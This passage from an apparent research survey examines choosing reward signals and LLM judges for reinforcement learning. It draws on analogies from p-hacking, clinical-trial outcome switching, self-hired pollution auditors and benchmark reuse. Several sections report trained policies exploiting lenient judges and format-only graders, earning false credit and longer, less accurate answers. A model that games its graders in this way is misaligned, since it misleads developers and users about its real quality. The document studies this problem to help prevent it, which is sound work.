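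The study also reports that 15 of 22 participants (68 percent) overfit their rewards. These 22 people had each tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy arrangements. The researchers trained agents on all of their rewards with three algorithms at standard settings. They counted a submission as overfit if any rejected reward beat it by at least 20,000 with any of the algorithms.

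This test is easier to meet than the formal definition. A total of 20,000 extra fed steps over 5,000 runs is only four per run, and each rejected reward had three chances to beat the submitted one. The test also doesn't check whether the submitted reward was better under the participant's own algorithm and settings, which is the first half of the definition. When the researchers compared averages over the three algorithms instead, the share fell to 46 percent (11 of 24). Either figure shows that people often passed over a reward that would have worked better elsewhere, but not that they did so because they tuned to their own algorithm.

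Follow-up work has focused on giving designers better information. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) returned to Hungry Thirsty with 11 practitioners, using a measure of how well a reward's ranking of behaviour agrees with a person's own. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) applied the measure to tuning rewards by hand in a simulated moon landing. The measure doesn't depend on training speed, but according to the 2025 paper, it can mislead designers if people's stated preferences don't reflect what they really believe.

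### What neither study tested

Both studies find that training speed depends on the combination of reward, policy and algorithm, not on the reward alone. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, the best reward model changed with the policy, and in Booth and colleagues', changing a single setting almost completely changed the ranking of the rewards. A developer who finds the evaluator that trains one policy fastest therefore has little reason to expect it to be the fastest for the next policy, or for the same policy later in training.

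Repeated training runs also matter, because results can vary more between runs of the same reward than between different rewards. *Why2Speak* (2026) found this when comparing reward designs for a policy that decides when to act and when to hold back. Grading more answers from a single run does not measure this variation, because they all come from the same trained policy. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) separates the variation in outcomes due to the reward from the variation due to chance in training. The reward seemed to matter more in simple grid worlds, and chance seemed to matter more in simulated robot control. Where chance dominates, a rule that runs each candidate reward only once mostly selects lucky runs.

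Neither study tested an automatic selection rule that uses speed alone. Razin and colleagues trained each policy against a fixed reward model. They did not use the results to choose the next reward model, which LASeR does, or to decide when to rewrite a rubric, which RACE does. Their reward models also scored each answer as a whole, while many developers now use judge models with rubrics. Booth and colleagues' participants did choose according to results, but they could see every agent's true performance.

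Automated reward design for simulated tasks usually has this advantage too. In *RF-Agent* (2026), a language model reads how the parts of a reward and the agent's success rate changed during training, then writes a new version of the reward. The model is instructed to raise the task score, not to speed up training.

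## Experiments with lenient and strict judges

Mahmoud and colleagues used judge models with rubrics, and their experiment comes closest to the comparison needed to choose a reward signal by training speed. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct once against a weak judge and once against a strong one, starting from the same policy and keeping the prompts, rubrics and settings the same. They ran the experiment on about 12,500 medical prompts and again on about 19,800 science prompts. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) supplied the reference reward.

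### The judges' errors before and during training

The researchers chose the two judges by having several models grade the starting policy's answers and comparing their verdicts with the panel's majority verdicts. They picked GPT-4o-mini as the weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B, which costs much more to run, as the strong one.

| Training judge | Domain | Criteria wrongly credited | Criteria wrongly refused | Exploitation rate during training |
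|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medical | 10.3% | 6.8% | Rises from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 19.8% | 4.4% | Rises from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medical | 4.8% | 3.2% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 5.5% | 2.4% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The two error columns are shares of all criteria, including those the answers really met. The panel found that the starting policy met about 30 percent of all criteria, so the weak judge wrongly credited roughly 15 percent of the unmet medical criteria and 28 percent of the unmet science criteria, compared with 7 or 8 percent for the strong judge.

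The exploitation rate measures how much of what the policy is learning is false credit. Every 25 steps, the researchers graded the policy's answers to 300 test prompts. A criterion is newly credited if the training judge marks it as met now but did not at the previous checkpoint. Then

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria).

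The false-credit rate is the share of newly credited weight that the whole panel rejects. If three newly credited criteria weigh 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects only the second, the rate is 30 percent. In the medical run with the weak judge, the rate rose from about 39 percent to about two-thirds by the end. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, also started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points.

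A rising exploitation rate does not by itself prove exploitation. Answers vary between checkpoints, so some criteria gain credit through the judge's random errors, and such gains make up a larger share of the new credit once real improvement slows. But the medical policy trained with the strong judge also levelled off late in training, and its exploitation rate did not rise. The weak judge's score also kept climbing after the panel's score had peaked, which random errors alone would not explain.

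The researchers sorted 53,447 false credits from the four runs into three types, with GPT-5.4 describing each failure and a smaller model classifying it.

- *Partial credit for compound criteria* (36.0 percent). The criterion asks for several things, such as a dose and a warning, and the judge accepts only some of them.
- *Implicit content treated as explicit* (34.6 percent). The judge infers a claim or a reason that the answer never states.
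- *Imprecise matching* (29.4 percent). The judge accepts a related concept, or the right general topic, in place of the specific claim.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions with both judges, and those proportions barely changed during training. Switching to the stronger judge made exploitable errors rarer but didn't eliminate any of the three types.

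### Which judge a speed rule would have picked

Mahmoud and colleagues did not apply a selection rule, but their results indicate what such a rule would have done. The table shows the medical runs' scores at several checkpoints, both on the independent HealthBench test and from the panel.

| Step | HealthBench, weak judge's policy | HealthBench, strong judge's policy | Panel score, weak judge's policy |
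|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 | 0.246 |
| 50 | 0.245 | 0.245 | 0.299 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 | 0.332 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 | 0.365 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 | 0.379 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 | 0.360 |

A rule based on the rise in each judge's own score would probably have picked the weak judge at all of these checkpoints. The weak judge's score rose much more than the panel's score for the same answers, while the strong judge's score stayed close to the panel's. The panel's score rose by about 13 points at best with either judge, so the weak judge's inflated scores would have determined the choice.

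The weak judge's lead would have appeared early. At step 50 the two policies had the same HealthBench score, which suggests they had learned about the same amount. At the start, 39 percent of the weak judge's new credit was false, compared with perhaps 18 percent of the strong judge's. The weak judge would therefore have given about a third more total credit for the same amount of genuine credit. This estimate is rough because it ignores credit that the judges withdrew.

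On HealthBench, the strong judge's policy led by only 0.0002 at step 50, too little to mean anything. Its lead grew to 0.012 by step 100 and 0.039 by step 450, which was more than a third of its total gain. The developer would therefore have learned almost nothing from a short trial, even with an independent measure. The checkpoint scores imply that, after step 200, the weak judge's policy lost 19 percent of its gain, while Mahmoud and colleagues report a loss of a quarter.

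The harm from the wrong choice depends on when training stops. In *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) trained the same starting policy against both judges again and graded the results with GPT-5.4 alone. In medicine, the policy trained against the weak judge peaked at 35.5 percent and the one trained against the strong judge at 36.7 percent. In science, the peaks were 36.3 and 39.2 percent. Repeats of one medical configuration had a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, so the difference in science is clearer than the small difference in medicine.

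After peaking, the weak judge's policy lost another 1.3 points in medicine and 2.7 in science. A developer who picked the weak judge and stopped at the peak would have avoided about half of the total shortfall, but could not have identified the peak from the weak judge's own score.

### A stopping signal without a judge

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a stopping signal that they call the self-internalisation gap. It relies on the fact that a policy writes much better answers when the rubric is part of its prompt. At each checkpoint, the policy writes ten answers to each of 300 prompts with the rubric included. The researchers then calculate how likely the same policy would be to write those answers with and without the rubric:

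Δ = average per token of [log π(answer | prompt) − log π(answer | prompt and rubric)].

Here π is the probability that the current policy assigns to the answer. If the average log-probability per token is −1.2 without the rubric and −0.8 with it, Δ is −0.4. Δ moves towards zero as the policy learns to write the same answers without the rubric as it would with it.

In each of the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. In the medical runs with the weak judge, they peaked at the same step for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter policies. For the largest policy, the gap peaked 75 steps before the panel's score. Stopping at the gap's peak left the panel's score at most 0.13 percent below its own peak, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 percent when stopping at the peak of the training judge's score.

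The signal works only if the answers written with the rubric stay good. In the weak judge's medical run, the panel scored these answers between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout, about twice the policy's highest score without the rubric. The high correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, since any two curves that rise and then level off will correlate strongly. The matching peaks are better evidence, though each configuration ran only once.

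The researchers used the gap to decide when to stop. They did not use it to choose between judges, but it could serve as a progress statistic for that too, because it does not depend on the training judge's verdicts. It still depends on the rubric, so a policy that had fully absorbed a bad rubric would have a gap of zero.

### A strong judge with an incomplete rubric

In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel models compared the final policy's answers with the starting policy's. They chose the final policy's answer on 85.8 percent of prompts when grading by the rubric, but chose the starting policy's on 78.4 percent when judging overall quality without the rubric.

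| Rating without the rubric (1–7) | Starting policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics are a likely explanation. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2 percent of the weight, while criteria that require correctness or forbid a fault carried 8.6 percent. During training, the share of criteria met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent in the first group and fell slightly, from 51.6 to 49.6 percent, in the second. The answers also became almost three times as long.

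Longer answers also contain more mistakes. Rezaei and colleagues had a language model extract and check the medical claims in answers from a policy trained with the weak judge. The number of claims per answer rose from 15.8 to 38.4, and the share that was false rose from 30.5 to 45.1 percent. False claims per answer therefore rose from about 5 to 17, while correct claims rose from about 11 to 21.

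If the ratings without the rubric are the reference, both judges have a negative reference gain. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. The strong judge is still the better of the two, but it would be best to keep the starting policy, and a rule that compares only trained policies excludes that option.

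These ratings may exaggerate the decline because the researchers instructed the models to pay special attention to factual correctness and to rate a long answer with several errors below a shorter, accurate one. On HealthBench questions, overall quality fell by only 0.24 points. Three models reversed their preference when their instructions changed, so a panel's verdict depends on its instructions as well as on which models belong to it.

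### Exact, noisy and format-only graders

In mathematics, a program can check the final answer, so researchers don't need a panel. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) trained OLMo-2-0425-1B, a small open model, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. One grader checked the answer exactly. Another reversed the first grader's verdict at random 10 percent of the time. A third passed every response with the required formatting tags, regardless of the answer. Each run lasted 80 steps, and Hou then used the exact grader to measure accuracy on 1,319 test questions.

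| Grader used in training | Its score before training | Its score after | Rise | True accuracy after | Share of attainable gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 44.4% | 100% |
| 10 percent reversed | 0.25 | 0.44 and 0.47 | 0.19 and 0.22 | 42.1% and 45.9% | 91% and 106% |
| Format only | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 26.0% and 22.5% | 30% and 16% |

Where two figures are given, they come from two runs with different random seeds. Accuracy before training was 18.3 percent. The attainable gain is the gain from the single run with the exact grader. The noisy grader's scores are given by the formula 0.1 + 0.8a, where a is the accuracy.

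The format-only policy earned nearly the maximum reward but achieved less than a third of the attainable gain in accuracy. A rule that compared the graders' final scores would have picked its grader, while one that compared how much the scores rose would have rejected it, because 94 percent of responses already had the right format. In the earlier model of three judges, the exploitable judge likewise loses its lead when nearly all responses have the easy feature before training.

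Selecting the grader with the highest score variance would have led to a different choice. At the start, the variance is about 0.15 for the exact grader, 0.19 for the noisy one and 0.05 for the format-only one, so this rule would have favored the noisy grader over the exact one. In this experiment, that mistake would have done little harm.

Hou also describes a problem with reusing the training grader for validation. In the format-only runs, the measured accuracy was therefore nearly 100 percent at all 80 steps, because the grader was measuring format. Only the exact grader showed how little the policy had learned.

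Random errors did surprisingly little damage. Reversing 10 percent of verdicts shrinks the expected difference in reward between right and wrong answers from 1 to 0.8, and Hou argues that group normalisation cancels this reduction. It cancels only part of the reduction according to the formula from Rad and colleagues, because the reversals also add noise to the standard deviation. The average advantage of a right answer over a wrong one still falls from about 2.6 to 1.9. Adam, the algorithm that applied the updates, adjusts for their overall scale and may offset some of this fall. Two runs with 30 percent of verdicts reversed kept 61 and 83 percent of the exact grader's gain at step 60 on a separate set of questions.

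The experiment compares random and systematic errors at very different rates. The noisy grader misgraded 10 percent of responses, while the format-only grader wrongly passed 76 percent of the starting policy's responses. The format-only grader passed about 93 percent of all wrong answers, so it could barely distinguish them from right ones. Random errors that frequent would also have slowed learning severely. The experiment does not show how a systematic error affecting 10 percent of responses would compare with a random one.

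Random errors did much more harm when Hou skipped training and used the same graders to pick the best of 32 responses. Reversing 10 percent of verdicts then eliminated 43 percent of the attainable gain. Training averages over many verdicts, but picking a single winner favours responses that passed by mistake, as in the winner's curse.

### How much leniency varies between judges

A selection rule can favour lenient judges only if the candidates differ in leniency. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, built 60 judges by combining ten models, three levels of prompt detail and two levels of reasoning effort. Each judge was given the correct answers and marked the same 600 responses to difficult exam questions as right or wrong. The judges' average accuracy was 96.5 percent.

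Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors that are wrong passes. This differs from a false-positive rate, since a judge that makes only two errors in 600 verdicts, both wrong passes, has a leniency of 100 percent. Leniency was 28.9 percentage points lower with the most detailed prompts than with the shortest, and differed by up to 56.1 points between models. Reasoning effort made almost no difference. The paper's error counts also give the share of all verdicts that were wrong passes or wrong fails.

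| Judges | Leniency | Wrong passes | Wrong fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest prompt, all models | 81.3% | 2.8% | 0.6% |
| Most detailed prompt, all models | 52.4% | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, all prompts | 97.2% | 5.8% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, all prompts | 41.1% | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, all prompts | 43.2% | 0.9% | 1.2% |

The detailed prompts reduced wrong passes by only about a quarter but tripled wrong fails. They also added rules, such as failing an answer for a single critical error, so the judges were no longer applying the same written criteria. When only the model changed, the criteria stayed the same, but the share of wrong passes still varied more than sixfold. A developer who tries ten models with one prompt is therefore applying a selection rule to judges that differ widely in leniency.

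The variation is probably larger where no correct answer exists. Even in this study, two judges that differed only in their model disagreed on 36.5 percent of the 47 most ambiguous answers. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote all the answers, so Gemini 3.7 Flash may have been lenient only towards a related model. The study also did not train policies, so it does not show which errors a policy could learn to trigger.

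### Reference panels made of models

Vaugrante and Hagendorff treated the judges' near-unanimous verdict as correct for 553 of the 600 answers, so any mistake that nearly all the judges made would have counted as correct. A panel of models has the same weakness when it supplies the reference reward.

Mahmoud and colleagues compared their graders with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each domain. They used macro-F1, a measure of agreement that gives equal weight to passes and fails and reaches 100 when two graders always agree. The panel models scored between 79.4 and 81.3, and the strong training judge scored about 80 in both domains. The weak judge scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

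The difference between the two judges looks larger when they are compared with the panel. The strong judge agreed with the panel on about 92 percent of criteria in both domains, while the weak judge agreed on 83 percent in medicine and 76 percent in science. Each panel model agreed with the other two on 95 to 97 percent. Percentage agreement and macro-F1 are different measures, but the contrast suggests that the panel models share grading habits that the experts do not, so some of the weak judge's disagreements with the panel may not be errors.

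This also affects the exploitation rate. Mahmoud and colleagues call it a lower bound because a false credit counts only if all three models reject it. But it is a lower bound only if those unanimous rejections are right, and the experts did not always agree with them either. The experts also graded answers from older models to different prompts, so the check does not cover the unusual answers that a policy may produce after long training against one judge.

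The choice of panel members also affects the verdicts. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open models judge pairs of answers from the same families, though no model judged its own answers. Each family's answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge in that family than from the other judges. Changing the panel's composition altered 18.5 percent of the outcomes compared with a balanced panel. The panel matched the human consensus on 57.1 percent of items, compared with 42.1 percent for always giving the most common verdict. These were older models, and in 55.4 percent of pairs a judge picked a different winner when the answers swapped places, so a panel of frontier models may well be more reliable.

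In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, both training judges and one of the three panel models come from OpenAI. Because the panel must be unanimous, an error that GPT-5.4 shares with a training judge goes uncounted, which would make exploitation look rarer than it is. The other two comparisons used only OpenAI models as graders. Rezaei and colleagues used GPT-5.4, and GPT-4.1 graded the HealthBench answers. Part of the strong judge's advantage on those measures could come from preferences that OpenAI's models share. Neither study had human experts grade the trained policies' answers.

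## What happened where people chose their measure after seeing results

The experiments comparing lenient and strict judges used judges chosen before training began, so they don't show what people do when they can switch to whichever measure gives the best results. Other fields have records of this. Psychologists decide how to analyse data they have already seen, medical researchers change the outcome measures of clinical trials, factories hire their own pollution auditors, and machine learning researchers tune their models to public test sets. The first three practices often produced misleading results, while the fourth did less harm than is theoretically possible.

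### One analysis, chosen after seeing the data

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, distinguish four ways of testing a hypothesis:

1. The researcher runs the only test there is.
2. The researcher runs one test, chosen in advance from several.
3. The researcher runs one test, but would have run a different one if the data had come out differently.
4. The researcher runs many tests and reports the best result.

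Researchers accused of running many tests and reporting the best result often reply that they ran only one. Gelman and Loken accept this, but argue that letting the data influence the choice of analysis also undermines the p-value. A valid p-value then has to allow for every analysis the researchers would have run if the data had been different.

One of Gelman and Loken's cases resembles editing a rubric. A study of arm circumference and political attitudes reported that men with bigger arms were more opposed to redistributing wealth, but mainly if they had high socioeconomic status. Among American students, the result was not significant when the researchers measured attitudes with all the questions from their Danish study. It became significant after they removed two questions that agreed poorly with the rest. Gelman and Loken say that such decisions may make perfect sense but clearly depend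 on the data.

A developer does much the same if, after the training curve levels off, they drop two criteria that a judge applies inconsistently. The new rubric may well be better, but the developer would have kept both criteria if the curve had kept rising, so a rise under the new rubric is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks. Suppose the policy has not improved, and the gains measured with the two rubrics have a correlation of 0.8. A developer who keeps the rubric with the larger gain and runs a single one-sided test at the 5 percent level will find a false improvement about 7.5 percent of the time.

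Such choices do much more damage together than alone. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) simulated experiments with no real effect and let the researcher choose between two outcome measures, add participants after checking the result, adjust for gender, and leave out one of three conditions. Each option alone raised the false-positive rate from 5 percent to between 8 and 13 percent, and all four together raised it to about 60 percent. Reporting the best of 18 independent tests would produce the same rate. According to Replication Index's *False False Positive Psychology* (2021), Simmons and colleagues warned that even this might be conservative, since real researchers could use more than four such options.

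In *False-Positive Citations* (2018), Simmons and colleagues recall that many researchers, themselves included, admitted to dropping measures, conditions or participants to reach significance. Everyone thought this was wrong "the way it is wrong to jaywalk", until simulations showed how much harm it did. Similarly, nearly all the practitioners in Booth and colleagues' survey had used trial and error to design rewards.

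The 60 percent applies to a researcher who uses all four freedoms to study an effect that does not exist, so it is not an estimate of how many published findings are false. Gelman and Loken's argument depends on what researchers would have done with other data, which nobody can observe. Their best evidence comes from two studies of the menstrual cycle that appeared in the same journal in the same year. One compared days 6–14 with all other days, and the other compared days 7–14 with days 17–25. Each found a significant result using its own comparison.

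They also expect little trouble where real differences are large and measurements precise. A developer who measures a gain of 0.30 with a standard error of 0.02 can make several such choices without creating a false improvement, but a gain of 0.03 could easily result from those choices.

When a researcher has several reasonable measures, a significant result on one doesn't justify drawing conclusions from that measure alone, even if it is the least noisy. Gelman and Loken also discuss how a researcher may defend choosing that measure after the fact, on the grounds that the significant result means it is probably the least noisy. Nguyen and colleagues use similar reasoning when they treat a low training loss as a sign of a consistent reward model.

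### Clinical trials that changed their outcomes

Medicine has rules intended to stop researchers from choosing their measure after seeing results. Before a trial starts, they are supposed to register its primary outcome (the main measure of success) and its secondary outcomes. The CONSORT reporting guidelines allow later changes if researchers declare and explain them in the published report.

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked whether researchers follow this rule. For all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015, they compared the reported outcomes with those specified before the trial began. They took the specified outcomes from the trial's protocol (its full written plan) if it was public, and otherwise from its registry entry. CONSORT listed all five journals as endorsers. The team sent the journal a correction letter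 for every trial with undeclared discrepancies.

| Journal | Trials | Trials with a public protocol | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Undeclared new outcomes per trial | Correction letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 86% | 96% | 2.9 | 0 of 20 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 54% | 82% | 4.1 | 0 of 11 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 13% | 71% | 8.0 | 16 of 20 |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 0% | 44% | 6.4 | 5 of 5 |
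| *BMJ* | 3 | 0% | 25% | 8.3 | 2 of 2 |
| All | 67 | 43% | 76% | 5.4 | 23 of 58 |

The reports left out 45 percent of planned secondary outcomes and added 365 new outcomes without saying so. They declared only 14 percent of all new outcomes. Journals where more protocols were public reported primary outcomes more accurately, which suggests that a public plan helps. But the comparison covers only five journals, two of which contributed just eight trials between them, and secondary outcomes do not follow the same pattern.

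The editors' replies help explain why the rules had so little effect. The *New England Journal of Medicine* said it lacked the space to report every outcome, although its trials had added almost three undeclared outcomes each. It also suggested that readers could compare the documents themselves, which took the COMPare team one to seven hours per trial. Editors at *Annals* wrote that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship", but CONSORT allows changes if they are disclosed. Goldacre and colleagues added two outcomes during their own study and declared both.

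Twenty teams of trial researchers also replied, and nearly all the replies contained inaccurate or problematic statements, according to a companion paper by Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019). One team argued that its outcomes counted as pre-specified because it had fixed them before unblinding, when researchers learn which patients received which treatment. But CONSORT requires researchers to declare any change made after the trial starts. Fixing outcomes before unblinding does offer some protection, because people who have not seen results by group cannot pick the outcome on which the treatment did best. Other teams replied that the main result was unaffected, or that they had not meant to manipulate anything, though Gelman and Loken showed that good intentions do not remove the bias.

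COMPare did not examine whether the changes made treatments look better. Goldacre and colleagues cite an earlier review of 27 studies, in which a median of 31 percent of trials had a changed primary outcome. In the eight studies that assessed statistical significance, switching favoured significant outcomes in half the trials. The evidence that undeclared changes are common is therefore stronger than the evidence about how much bias they cause.

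A developer who rewrites a rubric after watching a training curve is changing the primary outcome, usually with no registered original to compare it with. The consequences can also go further than in medicine, because the developer then trains the policy against the new rubric, which changes the policy as well as the reported result. Switching outcomes in a drug trial distorts the report but does not change how patients responded to the drug.

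### Auditors hired by the plants they audit

In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with high pollution potential must submit an environmental audit every year, and each plant hires and pays its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when plants can no longer choose their auditors.

Under the existing system, a plant could shop around for a favourable report, and an auditor could win business with a reputation for leniency. As safeguards, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, could bar those who filed false reports, and did not let a firm audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants that reported a payment had paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly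 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the required measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants and lasted two years. Duflo and colleagues put about half of the plants, chosen at random, under a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
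- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also took readings at a sample of plants under the old system. The paper's regression estimates imply the following shares of readings within the legal limit.

| Source of the readings | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Independent engineers | 55.7% | 61.5% |
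| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The new system removed about 80 percent of the false reports of compliance. Under the old one, auditors tended to report values just below the limit, which would attract little attention. For airborne particles, they reported that 73 percent of plants were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, while the engineers found only 19 percent in that range. The auditors reported 7 percent of plants above the limit, while the engineers found 59 percent.

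About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups and found it 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, mostly because of cleaner waste water. The reductions seem to have come from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. Part of the difference in pollution also comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and capping the highest 1 percent of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations. The evidence that auditors changed their reports is therefore much stronger than the evidence that plants polluted less.

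Reported pollution rose while actual pollution fell. A regulator who saw only the audit reports would have concluded that the reform had increased pollution. Similarly, a developer who saw only the falling reward in HarnessRL would have missed the rise in quality.

This is the closest experimental evidence on selection for lax judges. The researchers randomized which plants could choose their auditor, used independent measurements to find how wrong the auditors were, and observed how the plants responded. In reward selection, the evaluator corresponds to the auditor, and a reference reward corresponds to the engineers who took the independent measurements. A developer who keeps the evaluator whose score rises fastest is like a plant that keeps the auditor who gives it the best report.

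The comparison is weaker on how the leniency arises. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself and found that its auditors were 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance under the new system. Their leniency was therefore largely a response to who hired and paid them, rather than a fixed trait that plants had selected for. A judge model with fixed parameters cannot become more lenient in order to be chosen again. The auditors are more like an evaluator that changes in response to results, such as a rubric that a developer keeps editing until scores rise.

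The motives differ too. The plants wanted favourable reports whether or not they were true, whereas a developer usually wants a good policy and picks a lax judge by mistake. Unlike the plants, the developer therefore has a reason to correct the problem, but has to notice it first.

The experiment also does not show which of the four changes mattered most, because plants received them as a package. Duflo and colleagues expect the changes to work best together, since repeat measurements alone would leave a reputation for leniency valuable, and random assignment alone would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring. Only the accuracy bonus started at a separate time. When the bonus began, reported pollution at the plants under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but this part of the comparison was not randomised.

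### Test sets that survived years of reuse

The main evidence on the other side comes from machine learning. Thousands of researchers have tuned their models to the same public test sets, using earlier scores to decide what to try next. According to the theory of adaptive data analysis, this can cause serious overfitting.

Recht and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked whether years of reusing the same test sets had led to overfitting on two collections of labelled photographs, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. They built new test sets, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and ran existing models on them. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. But the models ranked in almost exactly the same order as before, and each point of improvement on the old test set corresponded to more than one point on the new one.

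The newest models' lead over older ones grew on the new test images. If researchers had been fitting their models to accidental features of the old images, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, because they came after the most tuning. Slightly harder images therefore seem a more likely cause of the fall in accuracy than overfitting. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) had already concluded that tuning on the test error had not led to overfitting on CIFAR-10.

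Roelofs and colleagues (2019) reached a similar conclusion in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*. They studied more than a hundred machine learning competitions on the website Kaggle. Participants see their score on one part of the hidden data each time they submit, but the final ranking uses another part. The two sets of scores differed little in most competitions, so they found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

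This is less surprising given how little picking the best score would be expected to inflate it. On a test set of 10,000 images, a model with a true accuracy of 75 percent has a standard error of about 0.43 points. If a thousand equally good models had independent errors, the best score among them would be too high by about 1.4 points on average. Real models share many of their errors, which reduces the effect further. Adopting only clear improvements, a habit Blum and Hardt pointed out, may also help.

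These studies tested only whether models had become fitted to particular images. The new images came from the same collection and labelling procedures as the old ones, so comparing results on the two sets can't show whether the labels are right.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Reusing a benchmark can do more harm when people hide their unsuccessful attempts. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers to their prompt, and the votes determine each model's score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies could privately test many versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released its Llama 4 models.

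This is the winner's curse again, and the dispute is mainly about its size. Singh and colleagues simulated the process and reported a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. Arena replied that they had chosen the spread between versions arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points from testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes came in after release.

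Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the difference was within the margins of error, which were about 21 points. Those margins imply a standard error of about 11 for each score, so a gap of 17 could easily arise by chance. But a company that published the higher of two such scores would overstate its model's performance by about 6 points on average, and by more if it tested more copies.

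Two versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models between them. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference between the versions, and Arena argues that helping developers find their best version is part of a benchmark's purpose. But it promised that when a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until that model had received 2,000 new votes.

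*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) estimates how many points a company could gain by publishing the best of 27 versions. Its results support Arena's earlier estimate for human voting, but not for judge models.

| Who judges the answers | Gain in a sample of 4,676 matches | Projected gain with 3,464 votes per model |
|---|---|---|
| Human voters | 45 | 10 |
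| One judge model with one prompt | 56 | 41 |
| Average over several judge models and prompts | 32 | 7 |

More votes average out the luck of which users voted, but not the quirks of a single judge model and its prompt, so a company can keep benefiting from those quirks.

It is also hard for outsiders to correct for the number of attempts, because they usually don't know how many there were or how similar they were. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) calculates that 27 related versions of a model may need the same correction as anywhere from 5 to 19 independent attempts, depending on how similar the versions are. The paper also examined 394 pairs of models ranked next to each other on another ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard. The higher-ranked model had a statistically significant lead in only three pairs, even before any correction for hidden attempts.

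New votes cannot remove every advantage. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on data that was 70 percent Arena conversations, its win rate on Arena-Hard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with limited benefits on other tasks. Arena objects that Arena-Hard uses 500 fixed prompts and a judge model instead of human votes, so the result may not carry over to Arena's own ranking. If it did, the model would keep its higher score in new votes, because it really would have become better at pleasing Arena's voters.

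Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which submits its models to the ranking. Arena has sold detailed evaluations to model developers since September 2025, and by June 2026 its annualised revenue had reached $100 million, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report. Like the auditors in Gujarat, Arena now earns money from those it assesses, but its rankings depend on votes from the public, whom the developers do not pay.

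### A fixed measure and a chosen one

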